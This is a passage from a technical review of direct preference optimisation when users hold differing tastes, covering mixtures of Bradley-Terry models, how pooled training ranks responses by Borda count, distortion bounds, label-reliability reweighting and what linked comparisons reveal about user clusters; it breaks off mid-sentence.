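# Direct preference optimisation for inferred user clusters: methods, data requirements and comparison with a single global objective

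## Preference pairs, direct preference optimisation and user clusters

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses. A person reads a prompt and two candidate answers and picks the better one; training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the winner and less likely to produce answers like the loser. In its standard form the method treats everyone who made those choices as if they shared one taste. Since 2024 several research groups have dropped that assumption. Their methods infer from the choices which group each person belongs to, and then train a separate policy for each group, or one policy that takes the group as an input. (A policy is a language model regarded as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.)

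The obvious alternative is to train a single policy on everyone's choices, which takes less compute and avoids dividing the data among groups. Whether separate policies work better depends mostly on how much people disagree, and on whether their choices are numerous and informative enough to tell the groups apart.

For example, an assistant might have two groups of users, one that wants short answers and one that wants long ones. The developer has a log of which answers users preferred, but no user ever stated a preference about length.

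### From a choice to a probability

One entry in that log is a comparison, or preference pair: a prompt $x$, two responses, and a record of which one a user preferred. The usual notation is $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. People are not perfectly consistent, so the standard account of such choices is probabilistic. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that every response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that

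$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no choice probability, because only differences in reward matter. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) explains that if people choose $y_w$ over $y_l$ more than half the time, $y_w$ must have the higher reward under this model. This is harmless if everyone in the population has the same taste, but less so if the population has two different tastes.

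### The DPO loss in three steps

The older route from comparisons to a trained model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses with high reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss on the comparisons can replace both stages. Their derivation starts from the same objective as RLHF:

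$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from it, and $\beta$ controls how strongly that divergence is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy could drift into responses on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

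The second step solves this problem exactly. Apart from a term that does not depend on $\pi$, the objective is $-\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big).$$

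The formula takes the reference policy and gives more weight to responses with higher rewards. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible to compute, and this had made the formula hard to use in practice.

The third step turns the formula round. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

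The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. The reward has gone and only policies remain. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

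Each of the two terms inside the sigmoid is an implicit reward, equal to $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy. The difference between the two rewards is the reward margin. The exact solution assumes a policy that can represent any distribution over responses, but a real network trained on finite data only approximates that solution.

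Suppose a user preferred the short answer to the long one, and $\beta = 0.1$. After some training, the log-ratio is +2 for the short answer and −1 for the long one, so the policy produces the short answer about 7.4 times as often as the reference policy did, and the long one about 0.37 times as often. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, which gives a margin of 0.3. The predicted probability that the user prefers the short answer is $\sigma(0.3) = 0.574$, and the loss is $-\log 0.574 = 0.554$. Before training, both log-ratios were zero, the prediction was 50% and the loss was 0.693. The prediction has changed little despite the large change in the policy because $\beta$ is small. A prediction of 88% would need a gap of 20 between the log-ratios.

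The gradient of the loss raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, giving more weight to pairs that the policy ranks more wrongly. In the example, the weight (excluding the constant $\beta$) has fallen from 0.5 to 0.426. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. They also derived the loss for rankings of several responses. Keeping only the top place in a ranking of three gives a loss for a ternary choice, in which a user picks the best of three responses.

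### Two tastes in one dataset

If a second user sees the same pair and picks the long answer, the same policy has a margin of −0.3 and a loss of 0.854 on that record, and the gradient has the opposite direction, with weight 0.574. If the two users share a reward function, their disagreement is ordinary noise, and the Bradley-Terry model allows for plenty of it. If one likes brevity and the other likes detail, the disagreement reflects a real difference in preference, but the DPO loss has no term that could distinguish this from noise.

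Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, make the second situation precise by means of user types. A user type is a group of people who share a reward function $r(x,y;u)$, where $u$ labels the type. Choices within a type follow the Bradley-Terry model; rewards may differ between types in any way at all. If type $u$ makes up a share $p_u$ of the users, the pooled choices follow

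$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_u p_u\,\sigma\big(r(x,y_1;u) - r(x,y_2;u)\big),$$

which is a mixture of Bradley-Terry models.

For one pair of responses, a single Bradley-Terry model can fit the mixture exactly, since some reward difference reproduces any percentage. Three responses are enough to show the difference. Suppose the short-answer type makes up 70% of users and assigns rewards of 2, 1 and 0 to a short, a medium and a long answer, while the long-answer type assigns the reverse. In the pooled data, the short answer beats the medium one 59.2% of the time, and the medium beats the long one equally often. A single Bradley-Terry model that fits both figures must predict that the short answer beats the long one 67.9% of the time, because the log-odds of the two comparisons add. The true figure is 65.2%, and collecting more data would not remove the discrepancy.

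Shirali and colleagues prove the general claim with a cycle. Under any single Bradley-Terry model, the product of the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A equals the product for the reverse cycle. A mixture can violate this equality, as in the example, where the products are 0.122 and 0.108. Some mixtures do fit a single model. If the two types are 50% each, every pair comes out at exactly 50%, which a Bradley-Terry model with equal rewards reproduces without error, although it describes neither type.

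A user type is the true group, which no one observes. A cluster is a group of users that an algorithm infers, and it may not match a type. An algorithm set to find three clusters will usually return three, even if the population has two types or none. Some algorithms place each user in exactly one cluster. Others compute a responsibility, the inferred probability that a user, or a single comparison, belongs to a given cluster. In the 70/30 population, if the reward functions are known, a user about whom there is no evidence has a responsibility of 0.70 for the short-answer cluster. If the user chooses a short answer over a long one, the responsibility rises to 0.945, and a second such choice raises it to 0.992. These comparisons are contested, meaning that the types tend to choose differently on them. A choice between a correct answer and a wrong one of the same length would have left the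 responsibility at 0.70.

The main reason to group users, rather than train a model for each one, is a shortage of data. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe a trade-off between bias and variance, in which one model for everybody is biased against anyone with unusual tastes, while a model per person is trained on so few comparisons that chance dominates it. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) presents clustering as the compromise between the two.

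It is still an assumption that real people fall into a few discrete types, and much of the evidence cannot test it. In their language-model experiments, Shirali and colleagues relabelled a public set of chatbot conversations using three rules, one favouring long text, one short and one medium-length. Because the experimenters created these types, recovering them shows that the algorithm can find known types, but not what it would find among actual users.

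### What the developer knows, and what to train

Some logs include a group label alongside the choices, such as a country or a setting that the user picked. A developer can then run DPO separately on each label's data without inferring clusters. The label may still be a poor proxy for user type, since people from one country can disagree about the length of answers as much as anyone else.

More often, the data include no label but do include a user identifier, which links each person's choices. Clustering methods are designed for this situation. The identifier itself carries no information about taste, but someone who chose a brief response once probably did so in other comparisons too, and the algorithm can look for such patterns across many users.

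Anonymous data does not show which comparisons came from the same user. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) consider a population in which half the users have exactly the opposite tastes of the other half, and each user answers once. Every pair splits 50/50, whatever the tastes are. The distribution of tastes is therefore not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind could not recover it. User identifiers would not help here, because with one answer per person there are no answers to link.

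Once a developer has groups, known or inferred, there are three things to build:

- **One policy per cluster.** The short-answer cluster gets its own model and so does the long-answer cluster. Each trains on its own users' comparisons, or on all comparisons weighted by responsibility.
- **One shared model conditioned on membership.** The model receives the user's cluster as an input, and what the clusters have in common, such as grammar and factual knowledge, it needs to learn only once. Chidambaram and colleagues note that their per-type policies can likewise share some of their parameters.
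- **One policy for everybody.** The plainest version minimises a global objective, one DPO loss over all users' comparisons pooled, and its answer to disagreement is a compromise that reflects how often responses win rather than how much anyone likes them.

A single policy can also be built without pooling. Chidambaram and colleagues first infer the types, then combine the resulting policies into one that keeps the largest regret of any group small. A group's regret is the reward it loses compared with the policy best for that group. Shirali and colleagues instead optimise for the average reward across types. They want a single policy because the developer may be unable to tell a user's type when the user arrives, and because on some matters a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety may be more important than individual preference.

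### Where the methods came from, and two confusing abbreviations

Statistical methods for grouping people by their pairwise preferences are older than language models. *Latent Preference Bandits* (2025) credits Vigneau and colleagues with fitting Bradley-Terry models to hidden groups as early as 1999. They used expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating group memberships and refitting each group's model. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) studied users of several types who each supply only a few comparisons, and showed that a cluster's estimated scores stay close to the true ones even if the algorithm assigns a few users to the wrong cluster.

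DPO appeared in May 2023. In April 2024, Park and colleagues proposed learning a reward model for each cluster of users, with guarantees on how much data this takes. EM-DPO, by Chidambaram and colleagues, also first circulated in 2024. It combines DPO with expectation-maximisation and needs no separate reward model.

The abbreviation "GRPO" has two unrelated meanings in the literature, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses both. One is group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the "group" is a batch of responses sampled from the model. The other is group robust preference optimisation (Ramesh and colleagues, 2024), which minimises the loss of the worst-off group of users and requires the groups to be known beforehand. The version of this method built on DPO is called group robust DPO, which avoids the ambiguity.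 The survey uses "GDPO" for one specific method, group distributional preference optimisation, although the abbreviation could be mistaken for a generic name for DPO with groups. This method trains a model to predict how beliefs are distributed across a population and then to write a response that fits a given belief.

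## What a single global objective learns when users disagree

It would be natural to expect a policy trained on a global objective to maximise the average reward across users. In general it does not. Shirali and colleagues show this with three equally common types of user who read summaries. One type strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one mildly prefers medium length. Their rewards are:

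| User type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Short and long summaries tie for the highest average reward. But in the pooled comparisons, users choose medium summaries over either short or long ones 50.3% of the time, so DPO ranks medium first.

### The mean of sigmoids is not the sigmoid of the mean

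DPO would recover the average reward if the share of users choosing one response over another equalled the sigmoid of the average reward difference. The actual share is an average of sigmoids, one for each type, and in general

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\sigma(\Delta r_u)\big] \;\neq\; \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}_u[\Delta r_u]\big),$$

where $\Delta r_u$ is the difference in reward between the two responses for type $u$.

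For medium against short, the three differences are +1, −3 and +1. Their average is −0.33, which the sigmoid converts to 41.7%, so medium should lose. But the three types choose medium with probabilities of 73.1%, 4.7% and 73.1%, which average 50.3%. The users who prefer short summaries care three times as much about this pair as the other two types, yet their choice probability is less than twice as far from 50%. The sigmoid flattens out, so beyond a certain point a stronger preference barely changes the choice probability.

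*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes the same effect as a reweighting of users. It assumes that each user's reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, and that the feature differences between paired responses follow a normal distribution. The pooled fit then points in the direction of a weighted average of the users' tastes, with each user weighted by the average variance of their choices. Users who choose predictably have low variance, so they get low weight. In the paper's two-option example, 70% of users gain 1 from an option and 30% lose $M$. With $M = 10$, the option's average reward is −2.3, but it still wins 51.2% of comparisons, and it would win the same share if $M$ were a million.

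In the summary example, with a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, pooled DPO writes medium summaries 36% of the time, whereas the policy that is best for average reward writes them 2% of the time. The difference in average reward is small, at 1.21 against 1.33. Separate policies for the three types of user would raise the average to about 3. Most of the loss in this example therefore comes from giving everyone the same policy, and only a little comes from DPO's choice of compromise. Correcting the objective for a single policy can recover only the smaller loss.

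The average reward is also a debatable target. Shirali and colleagues defend it by arguing that comparisons determine each type's rewards only up to an added constant, so a sensible way of combining types must give the same ranking whatever the constants are. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums do this, and the obvious choice is to weight users equally. Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Another problem is that a large reward difference in a Bradley-Terry model means only that someone chooses consistently. Someone who always picks the answer with bullet points may not care much about bullet points. Reading the difference as strength of feeling requires assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy for a given strength of feeling.

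### Ranking by Borda count

Shirali and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, pooled DPO's implicit rewards rank the responses to a prompt by Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen user prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Their result adapts one that Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved for RLHF.

The argument is short. Write $\hat r(y)$ for the fitted implicit reward of response $y$, and suppose that both responses in a pair come independently from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. At the minimum of the loss the gradient with respect to each $\hat r(y)$ is zero, which means that

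$$\sum_{y'} \mathcal{D}(y')\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big) \;=\; \sum_{y'} \mathcal{D}(y')\,P(y\succ y').$$

The right-hand side is the Borda count of $y$. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $\hat r(y)$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count has a higher fitted reward. If all users share one reward function, the Borda order matches the order given by that function.

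Trained policies match the theory fairly well, at least in a small artificial setting. Shirali and colleagues built an environment with 40 prompts and 40 responses arranged on a circle, and simulated three equally common user types. The policy with the best average reward favoured responses about 10 positions to either side of the prompt. A policy trained with DPO on a large set of simulated comparisons favoured responses at or near the prompt's own position, largely as the Borda counts predicted.

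*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), however, cites a result of Xiao and colleagues that RLHF follows pairwise majorities if only one evaluator labels each comparison. Majorities and Borda counts can pick different winners, but both count how many people prefer a response and ignore how strongly they prefer it. In the summary example, both rules put medium first.

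Anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the distribution of tastes, and Shirali and colleagues prove that they cannot reveal the ranking by average reward either. Knowing that even two answers came from the same person helps. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) instead proposes using the time people take to choose, since quick answers tend to indicate clear preferences.

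### The ranking depends on which responses people saw

A Borda count depends on the alternatives, so the developer's choice of what to show people affects what the policy learns. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three responses. One type assigns the responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other assigns 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward, at 5, compared with 4.5 for the first and 4 for the third. If the first two responses appear equally often in the data, DPO ranks the second on top when the third makes up 2% of the responses sampled, but ranks the first on top when the third makes up 4%.

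Users' preferences are the same in both cases, and the data are unlimited. The first response beats the second 49.8% of the time, but it beats the third 57% of the time, while the second beats the third only 52% of the time. The more often the third response appears, the more those comparisons with it count. In a real project, the candidate responses usually come from a language model, and replacing that model halfway through data collection could similarly change which of two closely matched responses ranks higher.

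Shirali and colleagues tested how common such reversals are in real survey data, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated a reward for each answer option in each group of respondents, then computed Borda rankings under different sampling distributions. Changing the sampling distribution could alter the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top choice for 136 of those. For half of the 306, the ranking changed after moving less than 23% of the probability from some options to others, starting from uniform sampling (a total variation distance below 0.23).

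One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The four options ran from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Under uniform sampling, the third option had the highest Borda count, although each of the three political groups ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Changing the sampling distribution by 0.2 was enough to change the Borda winner.

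This evidence reflects real disagreements, but it comes from survey answers, and the researchers inferred the rewards using a model of choice. It does not measure how often a trained language model would change its behaviour. In 80% of the questions, no change of sampling altered the ranking.

### How much average utility a single policy can lose

A wrong ranking does little harm if the responses are almost equally good. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss in utility using distortion, a quantity from voting theory. Distortion is the best average utility that any single policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that a method learns, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half of the achievable average utility.

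They scale utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and let each user choose $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(s\,(u(x)-u(y))\big)$. The number $s$ says how closely choices follow utility. (Gölz and colleagues write it as β, but it has nothing to do with the β in the DPO loss.) If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

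once there are many possible responses. This comes to 1.08 for $s=1$, 2.5 for $s=5$ and 5 for $s=10$.

The proof uses a population whose comparisons contain no information about which response is best. Let $s = 5$, and suppose 20% of users get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from the others, while the remaining 80% get 0 from the special response and 0.1 from each of the others. Users then split about 50/50 on every pair of responses, even though the special response has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others has 0.08.

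DPO can do considerably worse than this minimum. If nothing holds the policy close to its reference, DPO's worst case is at least about $s$ for large $s$, which is twice the minimum. With a limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy, the worst case grows exponentially in $s$, and it has no bound in terms of $s$ if the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently.

The exponential case depends on a mismatch between the comparisons and the reference policy. Most of the comparisons involve a response that the reference policy almost never produces. DPO fits those accurately at the expense of the rare comparisons between the two responses that the policy can realistically choose from, so it picks the wrong one of the two. Developers who train on a public dataset of other models' responses face a somewhat similar mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly DPO can do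 when the comparisons come from the reference policy itself.

Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the minimum in all these settings. It looks for a policy that no permitted alternative would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. It still produces a single policy for everyone, and the minimum applies to that policy too.

These are worst cases, and a typical population may lose much less. When users answer two or more questions each, the lower bound covers only methods that obey a particular voting principle (roughly, a response that loses to every other response must not get much probability). This restriction matters for clustering methods, which use the correlations between one user's answers. Gölz and colleagues note that a more elaborate method might exploit those correlations.

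*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the analysis to groups that the developer already knows. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response, and the policy is allowed to put all of its probability on that response, distortion within the group approaches 1. If the groups are unrelated to members' preferences, knowing them does not improve the worst case.

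They also simulated comparisons from real ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. Two methods that learned one distribution over coffees for everyone raised average welfare above that of a random coffee, but lowered it for several subgroups. For the worst-off group, mean distortion was 1.25 and 1.28 under these methods, compared with 1.12 for the random coffee and 1.08 for a policy that took group membership into account. Neither single-policy method was DPO, and coffees are simpler than conversations. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a rising average as evidence that no group has lost out.

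### When one objective is enough

If user types differ only a little, pooled DPO learns roughly the average of their rewards. The sigmoid is almost straight near zero, so for small reward differences the mean of the sigmoids is close to the sigmoid of the mean. Dividing every reward in the summary example by four is enough to correct the ranking. Medium summaries then win only 48.2% of their comparisons with short or long ones and correctly come last. The benefit of separate policies shrinks in proportion, from about 1.7 units of average reward to about 0.4.

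Disagreement between user types matters only over responses a policy might actually give. If the types agree on the best response, a single policy can serve them all, even if they rank the bad ones quite differently.

Aouad and colleagues give some idea of the size of the problem in a more realistic population, a simulated panel of "digital twins", or personas calibrated to real users. The standard pooled fit disagreed with the panel's average preference 12% of the time. Their alternative loss, which provably recovers the average ordering if tastes are symmetric around their mean, cut this to 8% while keeping a single objective. Whether a 12% error rate justifies changing the training method depends on whether the errors fall on the same people each time.

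Answers to some questions should not vary with the user's cluster. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues strongly for personalisation. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, she writes, aggregated training favours directness and the model suits the 40% badly. But she would keep universal safety constraints while letting formality, detail and technical depth vary, and she counts filter bubbles and psychological manipulation among the risks of personalisation.

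A clustering algorithm cannot by itself distinguish differences in taste from preferences for false answers. It groups people by what they choose, so it can group people who reliably prefer confident falsehoods just as it can group people who prefer brevity. The developer has to decide in advance which prompts to exclude from clustering.

Disagreement between users may not be a problem on many factual questions. Brodkey and colleagues had a language model rate six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" under sixteen personas that differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. Two of the answers were factually wrong, and the personas rarely rated either of them highest. The ratings were synthetic, but they illustrate why comparisons are usually pooled across users. When all types of user agree, each user's comparisons are evidence about the same preferences.

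Splitting users into groups leaves less evidence for training each policy. Brodkey and colleagues prove guarantees in which the main error term for a group shrinks with the square root of the number of users sampled from it, so the term is about three times as large for a group with a tenth of the users as for the whole population. Splitting along several attributes at once makes this worse, because $K$ overlapping groups can have up to $2^K$ combinations of membership. A developer who has few comparisons and expects mild disagreement would probably do better with one policy.

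### Treating disagreement as error

Some methods keep the global objective and try to make it robust by discounting labels that look wrong. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that every comparison has one true answer, and that annotator $k$ reports it correctly with probability $\eta_k$, the annotator's reliability. Let $p_i$ be the probability, according to the current policy, that the response recorded as the winner of comparison $i$ really is the better one. The method first computes the probability that the label is correct:

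$$w_i = \frac{p_i\,\eta_k}{p_i\,\eta_k + (1-p_i)(1-\eta_k)}.$$

It then updates the policy with a weighted loss,

$$-\sum_i \big[\,w_i\log p_i + (1-w_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big],$$

and sets $\eta_k$ to the average $w_i$ over annotator $k$'s labels. The steps repeat, with a moving average that smooths the reliabilities from batch to batch. When the base loss is DPO, $p_i$ is the sigmoid of the reward margin, and ordinary DPO is the special case in which every $w_i$ equals 1.

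RE-PO uses expectation-maximisation, as many clustering methods do, but its hidden variable is whether a label is correct rather than which group the user belongs to. A careless annotator and a user with minority tastes both disagree with the pooled prediction, and RE-PO can model either disagreement only as label error.

In the earlier example, 70% of users prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones, and the pooled choices favour the long answer 34.8% of the time. Suppose one user always picks the long answer and starts with a reliability of 0.9, the value that Cao and colleagues use. If the policy's predictions stay fixed, repeated full updates lower the reliability to 0.83, 0.72, 0.58 and then 0.42. Once it is below 0.5, $w_i$ is smaller than $p_i$ and the gradient changes direction, so each time the user chooses a long answer, training makes long answers less likely.

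Agreement with the policy on other matters protects such a user. If the policy gives a 90% probability to the user's chosen response in half of their comparisons, the user's reliability rises towards 1, and their choices of long answers keep most of their weight. The danger is therefore greatest in datasets made up mainly of contested comparisons, which are also the datasets that best reveal groups.

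The evidence does not show how often this happens to real people. Cao and colleagues trained on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 human annotators, and found high reliability for most of them, but their method discounted the labels of a sizeable minority. Compared with DPO, the method raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model, from 36.7% to 41.1% for a Llama 3 model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a Mistral model. Those scores measure general quality according to one judge, so they cannot show whether the annotators in the minority were careless or wanted something else, or whether the new policy served them worse.

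Some of the labels that the method discounts are plainly wrong. In some of the low-confidence labels that Cao and colleagues examined, the chosen response was off-task or inconsistent with the prompt. Cleaning up labels is reasonable, but a developer who suspects that there are several user types should look for them before discounting anyone's labels.

### A test on linked comparisons

A developer can check for user types without training per-cluster policies, as long as the log shows which comparisons came from the same user. The developer tests whether knowing a user's answer to one comparison improves on the pooled model's prediction of that user's answer to another.

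If all users share a reward function, knowing a user's choice in one comparison should not help predict their choice in another, because only independent noise remains once the two prompts and their responses are known. In the 70/30 population, it helps a great deal. The pooled model predicts a 65% chance that a user will choose a short answer over a long one. The chance is 84% among users who have already chosen a short answer in another comparison of this kind, and 30% among those who chose a long one.

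One way to run the check could be to use the joint-likelihood model that Shirali and colleagues developed to estimate how much types disagree. They train it on pairs of comparisons by the same person to predict the probability of both outcomes together. With a single user type, that probability equals the product of the two outcomes' separate probabilities. In the 70/30 population, a user chooses the short answer both times with probability 54.7%, whereas the product is 42.5%.

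A simpler version needs only small classifiers. The developer trains the pooled policy on some users and uses the others for two classifiers. The first predicts a user's answer from the pooled policy's reward margin alone, and the second also receives that user's earlier comparison and choice. If the second predicts better on users that neither classifier has seen, the earlier answer helps predict the later one beyond what the margin provides. The developer then repeats the procedure with earlier answers from randomly chosen other users to measure how much of the improvement arises by chance, or because the pooled policy is wrong in the same way for everybody.

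Some improvements do not come from differences in taste. A person who habitually clicks on the left-hand response is predictable, so the order of the responses has to be random and included in the classifiers' inputs. Careless users are also predictable, because someone who departed from the consensus once is more likely to do so again. Giving both classifiers each user's overall rate of agreement with the pooled policy, measured on comparisons other than the one being predicted, removes most of this effect. The remaining improvement should depend on the content of the responses. For example, a user who prefers long answers will depart from the consensus when the answers differ in length, but not when one is correct and the other is wrong.

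A clear improvement means that users differ in a lasting way, though they may vary along a continuum without forming groups. No improvement may mean that everyone wants much the same thing, or that the log contains too few contested comparisons to show the differences.

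## Which kinds of comparison reveal a user's cluster

Before collecting comparisons, a developer can decide how many answers each user gives, whether the log links answers from the same user, and how many responses appear side by side. These decisions determine whether the clusters can be recovered, however many users take part. The developer may want to learn which tastes exist and what share of users holds each, or to learn the taste of one particular user. Some designs reveal the distribution of tastes but little about any individual.

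Most of the theory assumes a linear reward. Each response has numerical features $\psi(x,y)$, which might measure its brevity, formality and accuracy. Each user has a list of weights $b$, one for each feature, and the reward is the weighted sum $b\cdot\psi(x,y)$. If $\Delta$ is the first response's features minus the second's, a user with weights $b$ chooses the first response with probability $\sigma(b\cdot\Delta)$. Chidambaram and colleagues assume a linear reward only to analyse what is identifiable, and their training method also works with other rewards.

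### One anonymous comparison per user

Chidambaram and colleagues prove in one line that exactly opposite tastes cancel out in anonymous data. Give half the users weights $b$ and the other half $-b$. The share choosing the first response in any pair is

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(b\cdot\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-b\cdot\Delta)=\tfrac12,$$

because $\sigma(-z)=1-\sigma(z)$. Doubling $b$ changes nothing, and neither does setting it to zero.

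An even split is not essential to the problem. The two types in the earlier 70/30 population also have exactly reversed rewards. If $z$ is the short-answer type's reward difference between two responses, the pooled choice probability is

$$0.7\,\sigma(z)+0.3\,\sigma(-z)\;=\;0.4\,\sigma(z)+0.6\cdot\tfrac12.$$

The right-hand side describes a different population, in which 40% want short answers, 60% do not care about length, and nobody wants long answers. Both populations give the same percentage for every pair of responses. A developer who chose the second description would train no policy for the 30% who want detail.

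What pooled binary choices record, for each taste, is the surplus of users who hold it over users who hold its exact opposite. Here the surplus is 40%, and the other 60% could be any mixture of tastes that cancel out. Bajari, Fox and colleagues (2009), in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*, work out the consequence for the moments of the distribution, which are the averages of the weights, of their squares and products, and so on. For responses that differ only slightly, the choice probability expands as

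$$\mathbb{E}_b\big[\sigma(b\cdot\Delta)\big]=\tfrac12+\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}\big[b\cdot\Delta\big]-\tfrac1{48}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(b\cdot\Delta)^3\big]+\dots$$

Only odd powers appear. The average weights are recoverable, but the variance, which measures how much users disagree, is not.

This seems to contradict the proof by Shirali and colleagues that anonymous comparisons cannot even rank responses by average reward. Their proof assumes that each type can assign any reward to any response. When two responses are nearly identical, the pooled percentages reflect the average reward, and if the reward is linear, these comparisons also provide information about responses that differ a lot.

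Bajari and colleagues also show a way to recover the missing variance. If a user's weight on each feature is independent of the weight on every other feature, the odd moments determine the even ones. For two features, $\mathbb{E}[b_2^2]=\mathbb{E}[b_1b_2^2]/\mathbb{E}[b_1]$, provided the average of $b_1$ is not zero. This is little help for clustering, because when users fall into clusters, their weights on different features are usually correlated.

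### Two comparisons linked to the same user

Linking each user's choices across comparisons distinguishes the two populations. Suppose each user chooses between a short answer and a long one twice. In the 70/30 population, 54.7% of users choose the short answer both times. In the population with 60% indifferent users, 46.0% do, although the overall rate of short choices is the same.

Shirali and colleagues turn this difference into an estimate of how much the reward difference between two responses varies across users:

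$$V(y_1,y_2)=\frac{J_1-(J_1+J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\overline{\Delta r})^2}.$$

$J_1$ is the probability that the same user chooses $y_1$ on both occasions, and $J_2$ is the probability that the user chooses $y_1$ and then $y_2$. Their sum is the overall share of choices that go to $y_1$, so the numerator is the variance, across users, of the probability of choosing $y_1$. The denominator converts this into units of reward, using the slope of the sigmoid at the average reward difference $\overline{\Delta r}$.

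For the 70/30 population, $J_1=0.547$ and $J_2=0.105$, so the numerator is 0.122. The sigmoid's slope at the average reward difference of 0.8 is 0.214, which gives an estimated variance of 2.66, compared with a true variance of 3.36. For the population with indifferent users, the estimate is 0.76 and the true value is 0.96. Both estimates are about a fifth too low because the formula treats the sigmoid as a straight line, but they rank the two populations correctly.

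The developer does not need to ask anyone the same question twice, and doing so would be a poor idea because people may remember their first answer. The joint-likelihood model from the previous section learns from pairs of different comparisons by the same person, and the developer then evaluates it with the same comparison in both positions. The average reward difference is calculated from the log-ratios of the policy in training.

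Variance does not show how many groups there are, because a smooth range of tastes can have the same variance as two sharply separated types. Shirali and colleagues use the variance estimate to correct a single policy rather than to find clusters. With two types of user and one pair of responses, the three unknowns are the first type's share of users and each type's probability of choosing the short response. Two linked answers give only two numbers, which are how often users choose the short response and how often they choose it both times. A third linked answer gives the missing number. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, similarly note that an established method for separating types needs at least three comparisons known to come from the same type of user.

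### Many comparisons from each user

With enough answers from one person, the developer can do without the rest of the population. The linear reward implies that

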